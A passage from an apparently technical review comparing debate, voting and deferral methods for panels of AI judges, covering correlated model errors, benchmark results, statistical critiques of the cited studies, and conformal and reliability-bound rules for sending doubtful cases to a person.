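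Conformity by a model that had been right explains at most 18 of the 100 failures. This doesn't contradict Wynn and colleagues, who counted flips, because a mistake that every model makes from the start produces none. The sample contains only failures, so we can't tell from it how many debate caused. A majority vote would probably have got many of the 65 wrong too.

In the 17 failures of selection, the right verdict came up during the debate but the panel did not settle on it. When a panel chooses between two responses, the right verdict comes up whenever the judges disagree at any point. Fixing these failures therefore still requires deciding which side of the disagreement to believe, which is the problem the panel was meant to solve.

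Confidence weighting makes shared mistakes harder to overturn, because adding log-odds counts a misconception once for every judge that holds it. If four judges are each 80% sure of the same wrong verdict, a fifth would need to be more than 99.6% sure of the right one to outweigh them. Calibrating each judge separately doesn't help, because judges can each be right on 80% of the verdicts they are 80% sure of and still make the same mistakes.

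Li and colleagues also tested giving each copy of a model a different way of reasoning, which should help if shared mistakes come from shared reasoning. On text questions, one copy reasons step by step, one first asks a more general question, and one writes a program. This lowered average accuracy on text benchmarks for all five models tested, compared with ordinary debate, and Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 53.9% to 42.6%. On image questions, where the copies described the picture in different ways, the method raised average accuracy for all five models, by 0.2 to 3.0 points. Different methods may help when they draw out different information, as they can with a picture, but not when one method suits the question better.

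### Mistakes that models from different companies share

Copies of one model share blind spots, and mixing models from different companies may not fully fix this, because different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong options at random.

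On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some pairs almost always gave the same wrong answer. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

When wrong judges choose the same answer, they can outvote a judge who is right. Suppose only one of three judges is right on a four-option question. If the other two chose at random among the three wrong options, they would match 33% of the time. At the average rate that Kim and colleagues measured, they would match 60% of the time, leaving the right judge in the isolated position where Wynn and colleagues saw the most flips. With only two possible verdicts, wrong judges always match, so the risk of a wrong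 majority depends on how often judges are wrong on the same cases.

The third dataset is the closest to an AI judge's work. Twenty models from five companies rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. If that carried over to verdicts, seven such judges would be worth only 1.4 independent ones. The true correlation is probably lower, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

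#### Stronger models share more mistakes

More accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies. On the four-option questions, a regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate, it predicts 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two points. On the second leaderboard, greater accuracy in both models added about five points, while a shared company added seven and a shared architecture eight.

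These models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much more accurate. If the trend has continued, the best current models from different companies are even more alike in their remaining errors, but that needs to be confirmed with newer measurements.

Giving more weight to accurate or confident judges has a drawback, because they are the judges most likely to be wrong together. But in Li's experiment with 38 judges on JudgeBench, using only the three most accurate judges still beat using all 38, so the gain in accuracy can outweigh the loss of independence.

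A judge can also share a mistake with the model it is judging. Kim and colleagues had single models grade others, marking an answer right whenever it matched their own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or model family. A panel that evaluates one company's model should therefore not consist mainly of that company's models.

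#### What mixing models achieves

Wu, Song and colleagues compared three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a group made up of Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. Under ordinary debate, the mixed group was more accurate on all four benchmarks. Mixing models raised accuracy from 74% to 82% on graduate-level science questions and from 53.3% to 86.7% on the AIME, a competition with only 30 questions. Giving the three copies of Claude different personas instead added only 2 to 7 points.

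The comparison doesn't show whether variety caused the gain. GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V3.2 may be better at these questions, and the paper doesn't report results for a group made up only of copies of either model.

Li and colleagues compared mixed groups of smaller models with groups of identical copies. On text questions, a mixed group of three scored 72.9% after ordinary debate, the same as the best identical group and well above the worst, at 63.6%. On images, the mixed group scored 61.9%, compared with 62.6% for the best identical group and 29.3% for the worst. Across three kinds of debate and two kinds of question, the mixed group beat the best identical group in only one of six comparisons. Mixing mostly protects against choosing a weak model, which is useful when there are too few labeled cases to tell which model is best.

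Adding a much weaker model can seriously lower a group's accuracy. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, the majority vote of three Llama copies fell from 61.6% accuracy before debate to 57.8% after it. When Mistral replaced one of the copies, accuracy fell from 51.8% to 43.6%. The mixed group started about ten points lower and lost another eight during debate, compared with four for the three Llamas.

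## Whether debate judges better than a simple vote

A panel that debates can be more accurate than one judge and still less accurate than a vote among the same judges. Choi and colleagues found this with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks. On average, one copy was right 72.0% of the time, the panel 73.8% after two rounds of debate, and a majority vote on the first answers 76.9%. The vote took five model calls per question, and the debate took 15.

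Studies that compare debate only with a single judge can overstate the benefit of debate, because some of the gain may come from asking several judges. A vote also uses several judges and takes less compute.

### General questions

The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, grade-school math, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, everyday knowledge and preference labeling. The table gives average accuracy across all seven for panels of five copies.

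| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds of debate | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Accuracy fell as the debates got longer, and after five rounds the Qwen panel did worse than a single copy. But much of the Qwen debate's deficit against the vote comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round debate 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the two-round debate 73.4%. Llama's vote still led by about 2.5 points without arithmetic.

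Voting works unusually well for arithmetic because wrong answers are spread over many different numbers, so the right answer can win with only a few votes. Voting loses this advantage when judges choose between two responses, because all wrong verdicts are then the same.

Some of the remaining differences amount to very few questions. On formal logic, Qwen's two-round debate beat the vote by 55.6% to 54.0%, a difference of two questions out of 126. Elsewhere in the paper, Choi and colleagues give 52.4% for the same setting, which would put the debate behind the vote.

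Preference labeling, in which the models chose the more helpful and less harmful of two texts, is a poor test of debate because the panels scored close to chance, which is about 50%. Qwen's panels scored between 46.7% and 50.7% and Llama's between 44.3% and 54.0%, whether they voted or debated. Voting can't amplify a skill the judges lack, and these judges couldn't reliably recognize a good argument either.

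Choi and colleagues also varied the design of the debate:

- **A central agent.** When one agent read the others' responses and wrote the next answer, accuracy fell below that of a single judge for both models.
- **A larger model.** Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B got 94.3% on grade-school math with a vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. On sentence completion, the figures were 86.7% and 86.3%.
- **Personas.** On medical questions, a panel with roles such as doctor and psychologist got 84.2% after two rounds of debate and 82.4% with a vote, a difference of five questions. On grade-school math, a panel that included a lawyer and an economist got 80.3% after debate and 93.7% with a vote.
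- **Following the majority.** The two label-free variants that steer judges toward the last majority answer improved on ordinary debate, but neither averaged more than 76.3%, compared with 76.9% for the vote.

In Morandi's test with stronger models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), a vote of three was also at least as accurate as five rounds of debate on both benchmarks.

### Choosing the better response

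Hu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of debate and voting on judging tasks, using panels of seven copies of a model and up to ten rounds of debate. In JudgeBench, LLMBar, MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything, the panel picks the better of two responses, and the last two include images. In the BIG-Bench questions, it judges whether a statement about sports is plausible, and in TruthfulQA it picks the true answer from three. Each cell of the table gives the vote's accuracy and then the debate's. The Qwen column uses a vision version of the model for the image tasks.

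| Benchmark | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 66.1 → 68.1 | 54.6 → 56.7 | 59.5 → 59.7 | 60.8 → 58.9 |
| LLMBar | 77.8 → 81.8 | 57.8 → 58.8 | 66.2 → 69.8 | 60.3 → 62.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 72.0 → 74.3 | 40.2 → 41.6 | 62.4 → 58.5 | 53.9 → 55.3 |
| BIG-Bench | 81.5 → 82.3 | 70.8 → 71.1 | 76.6 → 72.2 | 81.8 → 74.0 |
| MLLM-Judge | 68.0 → 69.3 | 61.6 → 62.8 | 60.9 → 60.4 | not tested |
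| JudgeAnything | 83.5 → 85.7 | 85.0 → 85.0 | 68.4 → 67.7 | not tested |

Debate beat the vote in 15 of the 22 comparisons, tied in one and lost in six. Gemini scored higher with debate on all six benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average. Llama and Qwen scored lower with debate on average, mostly because of BIG-Bench.

#### Which gaps exceed noise

The paper labels its error bars as standard errors, but they are about twice as wide as standard errors should be. JudgeBench has 620 cases, so a score of 66.1% has a standard error of

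$$\sqrt{\frac{0.661 \times 0.339}{620}} = 0.019$$

or 1.9 points. The paper gives 3.72, which is 1.96 times as much, the usual half-width of a 95% confidence interval. Anyone who reads the bars as standard errors will think the results are noisier than they are.

Even with that correction, only three of the 22 gaps are more than twice their standard error, and two of these favor the vote. Llama lost 7.8 points on BIG-Bench and Qwen lost 4.4. The third is Gemini's gain of 4.1 points on LLMBar. The scores and error bars there imply about 1,200 judgments, but the benchmark has 419 cases. If the same cases were counted several times, the error bars are too narrow. With 419 independent cases, the gain would be about 1.5 standard errors.

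These calculations treat the vote and the debate as if they judged separate sets of cases. Comparing their verdicts case by case could detect smaller gaps, because the test would use only the cases where the two methods disagreed. Gemini's lead on JudgeBench is 12 cases out of 620. If debate changed the panel's verdict on 10% of cases, a gap of that size would be only about 1.5 standard errors, and confirming a gain of two percentage points would take about 1,000 labeled cases.

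With Gemini, debate beat the simple vote on all six benchmarks, which is better evidence than the gap on any one of them. If the two methods were equally good and the benchmarks independent, one method would win all six about once in 32 tries. So debate probably helps Gemini a little on tasks like these.

Hu and colleagues suggest that debate helps most on complex tasks where the first verdicts vary, and little on simple ones such as BIG-Bench, where judges mostly agree. That could explain why debate would only match a vote, but not why Llama's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 74.0%. If there were roughly 1,000 questions, as the error bars imply, Llama's panel had about 78 fewer correct verdicts after debate than with a vote. If debate corrected 30% of the vote's mistakes, it must also have overturned about 16% of the vote's correct verdicts.

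#### What the gain costs

A JudgeBench case takes about 1,150 tokens to present and an evaluation about 170, according to the paper's counts for Gemma. Seven independent verdicts therefore use about 9,200 tokens. In each later round, every judge also reads seven evaluations, so a round uses about 17,800. The stopping test ended Gemini's debates after six rounds, which brings the total to about 116,000 tokens, more than 12 times as many as the vote uses. With debate, the panel judged ten more of the 620 cases correctly than it did with the vote.

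Choosing a better judge improved accuracy more than debate did. On five of the six benchmarks, a single Gemini verdict was more accurate than a debate among seven copies of any of the smaller models. On JudgeBench, seven debating copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 68% accuracy, while Norman and colleagues measured 96% for a single Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Checking a solution against a reference answer

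In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), debate was less accurate than a single judge in every configuration compared. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. The test covered math, science and general reasoning, with 64,824 judgments per configuration.

In the debates, three judges gave independent verdicts, then criticized one another's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. Some panels used three copies of one model at different sampling temperatures, and others used three different models.

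| Panel | Strongest member alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen3-4B | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Three Phi-4-mini | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| Three Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| Three Qwen3-0.6B | 76.4% | 75.6% |
| Three Llama-3.2-1B | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | 86.0% | 83.9% |

With so many judgments, even a drop of 0.7 points is too large to be chance. But the baseline is one judge rather than a vote among the same three, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of debate. Two copies in each same-model panel ran at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.9, which may have made their first verdicts worse. The mixed panels also included weaker models, whose errors would have affected a vote too.

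In the Qwen3-4B debates that Laddha and colleagues examined, the debate stopped if all three copies agreed at the start. When they disagreed, the others' wrong arguments swayed a correct judge in 35 to 40% of cases. The researchers describe this as a judge coming to doubt its verdict against two opposing arguments. A vote would also have been wrong in such a case, because the correct judge was already outnumbered. These reversals make the debate worse than a single judge that started out right, but the debate does worse than a vote only when it overturns a correct majority.

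The top judges made mostly the same mistakes, and voting itself added almost nothing here. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten panels of three drawn from the five best judges. The best panel reached 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4, the best single judge, a difference of about 39 judgments out of 64,824. They also picked that panel using the same data they scored it on, so even this small lead is probably too high.

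How long a judge could reason before answering mattered far more on some tasks. Qwen3-4B judged solutions to WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, with 71.4% accuracy when it had to answer within ten tokens and 94.6% when it could reason at length. But on a set of varied grade-school math problems, longer reasoning lowered its accuracy from 97.7% to 91.6%. A developer with spare compute could try both settings on a labeled sample before running a debate.

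### Scoring essays and summaries

When judges give scores, the equivalent of a simple vote is averaging their independent scores. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested debate on scoring tasks, using 600 Korean student essays and 700 news summaries that people had already scored from 1 to 5. They ran six models, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3.5-27B.

The main debate paired two copies of one model. The strict copy was prompted to assume that the text had flaws, and the lenient copy was prompted to recognize its strengths. They exchanged scores and reasons for four rounds, and the result was the average of their final scores. In a second version, both copies had the same neutral prompt. In a third, the strict and lenient copies saw each other's reasons but not each other's scores.

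The table shows two measures averaged over the six models. The error is the root mean square distance from the human score, so lower is better. The rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the texts matches the human ranking, so higher is better.

| Method | Essays: error | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: error | Summaries: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
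| One strict judge | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| One lenient judge | 0.582 | 0.478 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Neutral debate | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient debate | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict and lenient debate, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

A single neutral judge did best at ranking the texts on both tasks and had a smaller error than any debate. The lenient judge had an even smaller error but ranked the texts less well. People had scored these texts generously, averaging 3.49 for essays and 4.29 for summaries, and the neutral judge gave both lower scores than people did. Song and colleagues suspect that the lenient prompt simply offset that gap.

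#### Why the strict judge won

Most of the loss came from assigning the judges strict and lenient roles. Working alone, the strict judge scored essays 0.75 points below people, and the lenient one scored them 0.09 points above. Averaging their independent scores would give a result 0.33 points too low, but the result after debate was 0.59 points too low. On summaries, the average would be 0.34 points too low, and the result after debate was 0.45 points too low. Debate produced lower scores than averaging because the lenient judge conceded more than the strict one.

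Flaws may be easier to prove than strengths. Both copies were prompted to accept only points they could verify in the text, and a spelling mistake is easier to point to than good organization.

Agreement was again a poor guide to accuracy. On the essays, the two copies of Qwen3.5-27B ended closest together, 0.002 points apart on average, but had the largest error of any pair, 1.281. The two copies of Gemma-3-4B stayed furthest apart, at 0.56 points, but had the second-smallest error, 0.600.

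Assigning the roles to different models didn't fix the problem. When Qwen3.5-9B was the strict judge and Gemma-3-27B the lenient one, the error on essays rose to 1.143, compared with 0.640 and 0.528 for the two models working alone. None of the four mixed pairings beat the best single judge. Hiding the scores made the results worse on average, so showing them seems to have helped the copies coordinate more than it distorted the debate.

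#### Neutral debate

Without the strict and lenient roles, debate did about as well as a single judge on summaries, where the difference in error could easily be chance, and somewhat worse on essays. The models ran at a temperature of 0, so two copies with the same prompt should have started with nearly identical scores and had little to debate. The test probably measured the effect of rereading and revising more than the effect of disagreement.

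Qwen3.5-27B was an exception. Neutral debate improved its rank correlation on both tasks and lowered its error from 0.938 to 0.864 on essays and from 0.799 to 0.734 on summaries. For Gemma-3-27B, the other of the two largest open models tested, debate improved only the error on essays, and only slightly.

These results seem to conflict with *ChatEval*, where debate helped only when the two judges had different personas. The kind of role may explain the difference, since a persona can lead a judge to notice something new, while an instruction to be strict mainly changes the score it gives for the same observations. *ChatEval*'s gains were also small.

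### Two-sided debate

Two-sided debate, in which a separate judge considers an argument for each answer, also scored lower than a vote on all five benchmarks in Hu and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On JudgeBench, for example, debate scored about 61% and the vote 66%. Three of the five gaps are larger than twice their standard error. The largest gap, 12 points on JudgeAnything, is hard to interpret because the scores imply that the two methods judged different numbers of cases, about 180 and 133.

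Researchers developed two-sided debate for a different problem, in which a weak judge must assess a more knowledgeable model. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments by Michael et al. (2023), Khan et al. (2024) and Kenton et al. (2024). Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many errors by human judges in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent in a debate could point out.

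Consultancy is a weaker baseline than a vote. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer gives the judge only misleading arguments, whereas a debate always includes someone arguing for the right one. Beating consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate would beat a vote among several independent judges.

More recent work is mixed:

- *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies weaker judges who label a stronger model's answers for use as a training reward. Its title gives the conclusion. The paper also describes 2025 experiments with four oversight games, in which debate gave weaker overseers the highest success rate at a fixed gap in skill. Success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system got stronger.
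- *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the contest with an exchange in which two expert models try to resolve their disagreement. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and the experts included Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges did better with this method than with two-sided debate in 10 of 12 conditions.
- *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that, among AI judges without an assigned persona, hearing a debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2. It lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and the open models.

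The paper reporting that last experiment suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debating model to benefit, and that the open models were weaker at evaluating its arguments. In the same study, most ways of combining several judges gave no significant gain, and going from three judges to seven brought no reliable benefit. A confidence-weighted vote worked best for both human and AI judges. Adding AI judges to a human jury did not raise the people's accuracy significantly more than letting them deliberate among themselves.

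### When debate helped

Debate can beat a vote only when the judges start out divided, apart from the rare unanimous panels that change their verdict. With seven judges who are each right 60% of the time and a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, about 66% of panels start out unanimous. Another 18% are divided with a correct majority, and the remaining 16% are divided with a wrong one. Debate could therefore add at most about 16 percentage points to the vote's accuracy, or remove at most about 18.

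Debate judges better than a simple vote only if it overturns more wrong majorities than right ones. This requires judges who disagree for a reason that one of them can explain. Copies of one model that differ only through random sampling rarely have such a reason, although they can catch each other's mistakes in a long calculation.

Debate can help more on difficult cases, as long as the judges can check the arguments. It raised accuracy sharply on Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, where most first answers were wrong and every claim was easy to test. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, debate helped when the first model was unsure and mostly did harm when the model was confident. But on Choi and colleagues' preference labels, where the judges were at chance, neither debating nor voting helped.

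Stronger models benefited from debate more often, probably because they are better at telling a sound argument from a persuasive one. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Gemini gained on every benchmark, while Llama and Qwen lost on average. Qwen3.5-27B was the only model that neutral debate improved on both measures in both of Song and colleagues' tasks, and GPT-5.2 was the only AI judge without a persona that two-sided debate helped significantly. But Gemma-3-4B, the weakest model in most of Hu and colleagues' tests, also made small gains.

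How much debate helps depends on how hard the cases are for the models. The models in Morandi's test gained nothing from debate, but a vote already got at least 94% of the questions right. Today's strongest models would probably gain little on most of the benchmarks in this comparison for the same reason. Debate is more likely to help them on cases they still find hard, such as long proofs or large code changes, but these experiments didn't test that.

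## When to give a verdict and when to send the case to a person

If a panel has to give a verdict on every case, some of its verdicts will be wrong even when the judges agree. Deferral lets the system pass doubtful cases to a person or a stronger system instead. Unanimity is a poor guide to which cases are doubtful, so three methods from 2026 use labeled cases to estimate how far to trust a panel's confidence.

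### Conformal prediction with two verdicts

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang and colleagues apply it to debates and call the result conformal social choice. The system gives a verdict if the set contains exactly one answer and otherwise sends the case to a person.

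Suppose three judges compare two responses, and the set of verdicts should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. There are 19 labeled cases.

1. The panel debates each labeled case for a fixed number of rounds. Every judge then states a probability for each verdict, and the program averages them.
2. For each case, the program records how much probability the panel gave to the wrong verdict. This is the case's score.
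3. The program sorts the scores and takes the one at rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $n$ is the number of labeled cases and $\alpha$ is the allowed miss rate. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the two largest scores are 0.70 and 0.92, the 18th smallest is 0.70.
4. In a new case, a verdict enters the set if its average probability is at least 1 − 0.70 = 30%.

If three judges give response 1 probabilities of 90%, 60% and 75%, the average is 75%. Response 2 averages 25%, which is below the cutoff, so the system chooses response 1. If the third judge gives response 1 45% instead, the averages are 65% and 35%. Both meet the cutoff, so the system sends the case to a person.

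If the new case comes from the same source as the labeled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore takes one of the lowest 18 places 90% of the time, and the set then contains the right verdict. This holds even if the judges' probabilities are inaccurate. If judges are often confident and wrong, the labeled cases have higher scores, which raises the threshold and leads to more deferrals.

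When there are only two possible verdicts, the procedure reduces to a cutoff on the panel's average confidence. In the example, the system acts when average confidence in the leading verdict is above 70%. A reviewer learns nothing from a set that contains both verdicts, though a shortlist from ten options might help.

A very accurate panel can produce empty sets. If the threshold were 0.20, a verdict would need at least 80% to qualify, so neither would qualify in a case split 65% to 35%. Wang and colleagues send such cases for full manual review.

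### What the guarantee covers

If the round is chosen in advance, the set contains the right verdict at least as often as the target rate, on average over cases like the labeled ones. This guarantee doesn't apply to any particular case or subject, or to the accuracy of the verdicts the system gives.

A set with both verdicts always contains the right one, so all the misses are among the other cases. Suppose the system defers 40 of 100 cases and gives a verdict on the rest. With a 90% target, all ten allowed misses could be among those 60 verdicts, which would make them 83% accurate. If the system gives a verdict on only six of the 100 cases, a 95% target allows five of the six to be wrong.

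The guarantee also fails if the system stops at the first round in which the set contains only one verdict. Each round gives a wrong verdict another chance to be the only one in the set, which is the repeated-checking problem that Wald designed his sequential test to solve. Wang and colleagues therefore report their early-stopping results without claiming a guarantee.

### How many wrong consensuses it caught

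Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debated ten-option exam questions in eight subjects for four rounds, counting their first answers as a round. Half the questions in each subject were used to set that subject's threshold for a 95% target, and the other half, 4,158 in total, were used to test it. By the last round, all three judges agreed on 4,020 questions and were wrong on 586 of them.

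The set contained more than one answer for 480 of the 586 wrong consensuses (81.9%) and about 1,100 of the 3,434 right ones (31.9%), and these were flagged for review. The consensuses that passed were right 95.7% of the time, compared with 85.4% for all consensuses. About 70% of the flagged consensuses were also right.

The last two columns of the table describe the version that stops early. Its accuracy figures leave out questions it answered only in the last round.

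| Subject | Wrong consensuses flagged | Right consensuses flagged | Questions answered | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 6.2% | 90.0% |
| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% | 34.2% | 93.0% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% | 52.6% | 95.5% |
| Psychology | 91.2% | 43.3% | 54.1% | 94.7% |
| Economics | 62.0% | 26.5% | 73.9% | 93.9% |
| Chemistry | 82.5% | 18.8% | 78.8% | 96.8% |
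| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% | 87.2% | 95.7% |
| Math | 11.4% | 0.6% | 98.2% | 94.6% |

Across all subjects, the system answered about 63% of the questions and deferred the rest to a person. In law, it deferred nearly all the wrong consensuses because it deferred nearly every question. The paper's largest accuracy gain over stopping at consensus was in law, from 67.9% to 90.0%, but it rests on only about 30 answered questions. In math, the system gave 31 of the 35 wrong consensuses as verdicts, because the panel was accurate enough to meet the 95% target while answering almost every question. The method separated right from wrong consensuses best in physics and chemistry.

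The system deferred more often on two benchmarks with four options per question. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it flagged 90.8% of wrong consensuses but also 74.2% of right ones. On the science questions of GPQA, it flagged 87.3% of wrong consensuses and 61.6% of right ones. Wang and colleagues did not test a panel that chooses between two verdicts.

A simpler rule is to give a verdict only when the leading answer's average probability is at least 95%. On the exam questions, this did about as well as conformal prediction, sending 79.4% of the wrong consensuses to a person but only 26.8% of the right ones. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and a list of candidates for the reviewer. Giving more confident judges more weight in the averaging changed accuracy by a mean of only 0.4 points.

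Debate can make confidence less useful when the target is stricter. With a 99% target, the threshold depends on the worst 1% of labeled cases, and debate made the judges more certain in those cases too. The average set grew between the first and last rounds in all eight subjects. In economics it grew from 5.4 to 7.3 options, and in law it ended at 9.2 of the ten options.

### Comparing a case with its nearest labeled cases

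Conformal social choice uses one threshold for every case in a subject. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how reliable the panel is in the state the debate has reached. It uses the same three models and four rounds. After each round, the program does the following.

1. It reduces the debate to two numbers, the leading answer's average probability and its lead over the runner-up.
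2. It finds the 128, 256 and 512 labeled cases whose numbers were most similar at that round, and calculates how often the panel was right in each group.
3. It subtracts two safety margins from each share and keeps the highest result as a lower bound on the chance that the answer is right.
4. If the bound reaches the required level, the system gives the answer. Otherwise the debate continues, and after the last round the system defers.

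The bound is

$$L = \max_k\left[\hat q_k - b_k - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(12/\delta)}{2k}}\right]$$

where $\hat q_k$ is the share of the $k$ nearest cases that the panel got right. The margin $b_k$ allows for differences between those cases and the new one. The last term allows for luck in the labeled sample, and the 12 counts the four rounds and three group sizes, since each combination is another chance for the bound to be too high.

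With $\delta$ = 0.03, the luck margin is 0.15 for 128 neighbors and 0.076 for 512. If the panel was right on 99% of the 512 neighbors and $b_k$ is 0.01, the bound is 0.99 − 0.076 − 0.01 = 0.904. If it was right on all of the closest 128, the bound is at most 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

#### Dividing the error budget

The user chooses a budget $\beta$, the largest acceptable chance that the system acts and is wrong. The method splits it into three parts:

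$$\beta = \delta + \alpha + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\delta$, covers the chance that an unlucky labeled sample made the bound $L$ too high. The second, $\alpha$, is the error that remains when the bound is correct, so the system acts when $L$ is at least $1-\alpha$. The third, $\varepsilon$, covers the loss from reducing a whole debate to two numbers. Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.03 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.02, so a budget of 15% leaves 10% for $\alpha$ and requires a bound of at least 0.90.

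The budget counts wrong verdicts as a share of all cases, including deferred ones. If the system gives verdicts on 30% of cases with a 15% budget, the theory allows up to 22% of those verdicts to be wrong.

The margins also set a minimum budget of about 12.7%, below which the method defers every case. The luck margin alone is at least 0.076, so the bound can't exceed 0.924 even if every neighbor was right. With a 10% budget, the method deferred every case in all the benchmarks tested.

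#### The assumptions

The guarantee depends on three main assumptions:

- The labeled cases and the new ones come from the same source.
- The margin $b_k$ is large enough, so the panel isn't much less reliable on the new case than on its neighbors.
- Where the system acts, no debate is more than two percentage points less reliable than its two numbers suggest.

If either of the last two assumptions can fail, the chance of failure adds to the budget. Wang and colleagues tested both with checks that can show an assumption is wrong but can't prove it right. Doubling the margin $b_k$ reduced the share of cases acted on by only one to three percentage points, which suggests the original margin was large enough.

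For an AI judge, the last assumption is probably the hardest to meet. With two verdicts, the runner-up's probability is one minus the leader's, so it adds no information. The nearest labeled cases are then those with similar confidence. A code review and an essay comparison can be neighbors even if the panel is much better at judging code.

#### Results

The researchers set each benchmark's budget as a multiple of the panel's error rate on the training data. The table gives the share of cases the system acted on and its accuracy on them, first with that budget and then with a fixed budget of 15%.

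| Benchmark | Panel's error rate | Chosen budget | Acted on | Accuracy | Acted on, 15% budget | Accuracy, 15% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 74.9% | 98.5% |
| ARC | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 0% | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 29.8% | 98.0% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 0% | – |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 0% | – |
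| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 0% | – |

The system used only 9 to 12% of its budget on the first four benchmarks, a result Wang and colleagues emphasize. Usage was low mostly because the selection procedure looked for budgets large enough that the system would use at most 10% of them on training data. Every chosen budget is also larger than the panel's own error rate, so a system that answered every question would have stayed within it too.

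The fixed budget is a more meaningful test. With it, the system gave very accurate verdicts on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro but deferred every case on the other four benchmarks. One of those was ARC, a set of school science questions, where it deferred every case with a 15% budget even though the panel was wrong only 5% of the time.

A plain confidence cutoff again did about as well as the full method. When the researchers tuned one to act on the same share of cases, its accuracy was within 0.4 points of the full method's on the first four benchmarks. They claim their method still has an advantage because a user can set a budget in advance without searching for a cutoff on each task.

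The method also needs many labeled cases. With a 15% budget on MMLU-Pro, it acted on 26.8% of questions when it could search 5,319 labeled cases, 23.9% with 2,659 and 0.1% with 1,329. With fewer labeled cases, the neighbors are less similar to the new case and the margin $b_k$ grows. Conformal prediction needs far fewer labeled cases. A 95% target is possible with as few as 19, although the threshold is unreliable with a sample that small.

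### One confidence for the final verdict

Both methods start from an average of the judges' final probabilities, which ignores their judgments from before the debate. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* combines confidence from before and after the debate. It studies two models that debate for one round, which gives four answers, each with a confidence. Its main method, confidence-gated fusion, has four steps.

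1. A curve fitted on labeled cases corrects each confidence.
2. Each model's answer after the debate replaces its first answer only if its log-odds rose by more than a learned amount. Otherwise the first answer stays.
3. If the two remaining answers agree, the program adds their log-odds. If they differ, it picks the more confident one and subtracts the other's log-odds.
4. It multiplies the result by a learned discount $w$, because the two models partly repeat the same evidence.

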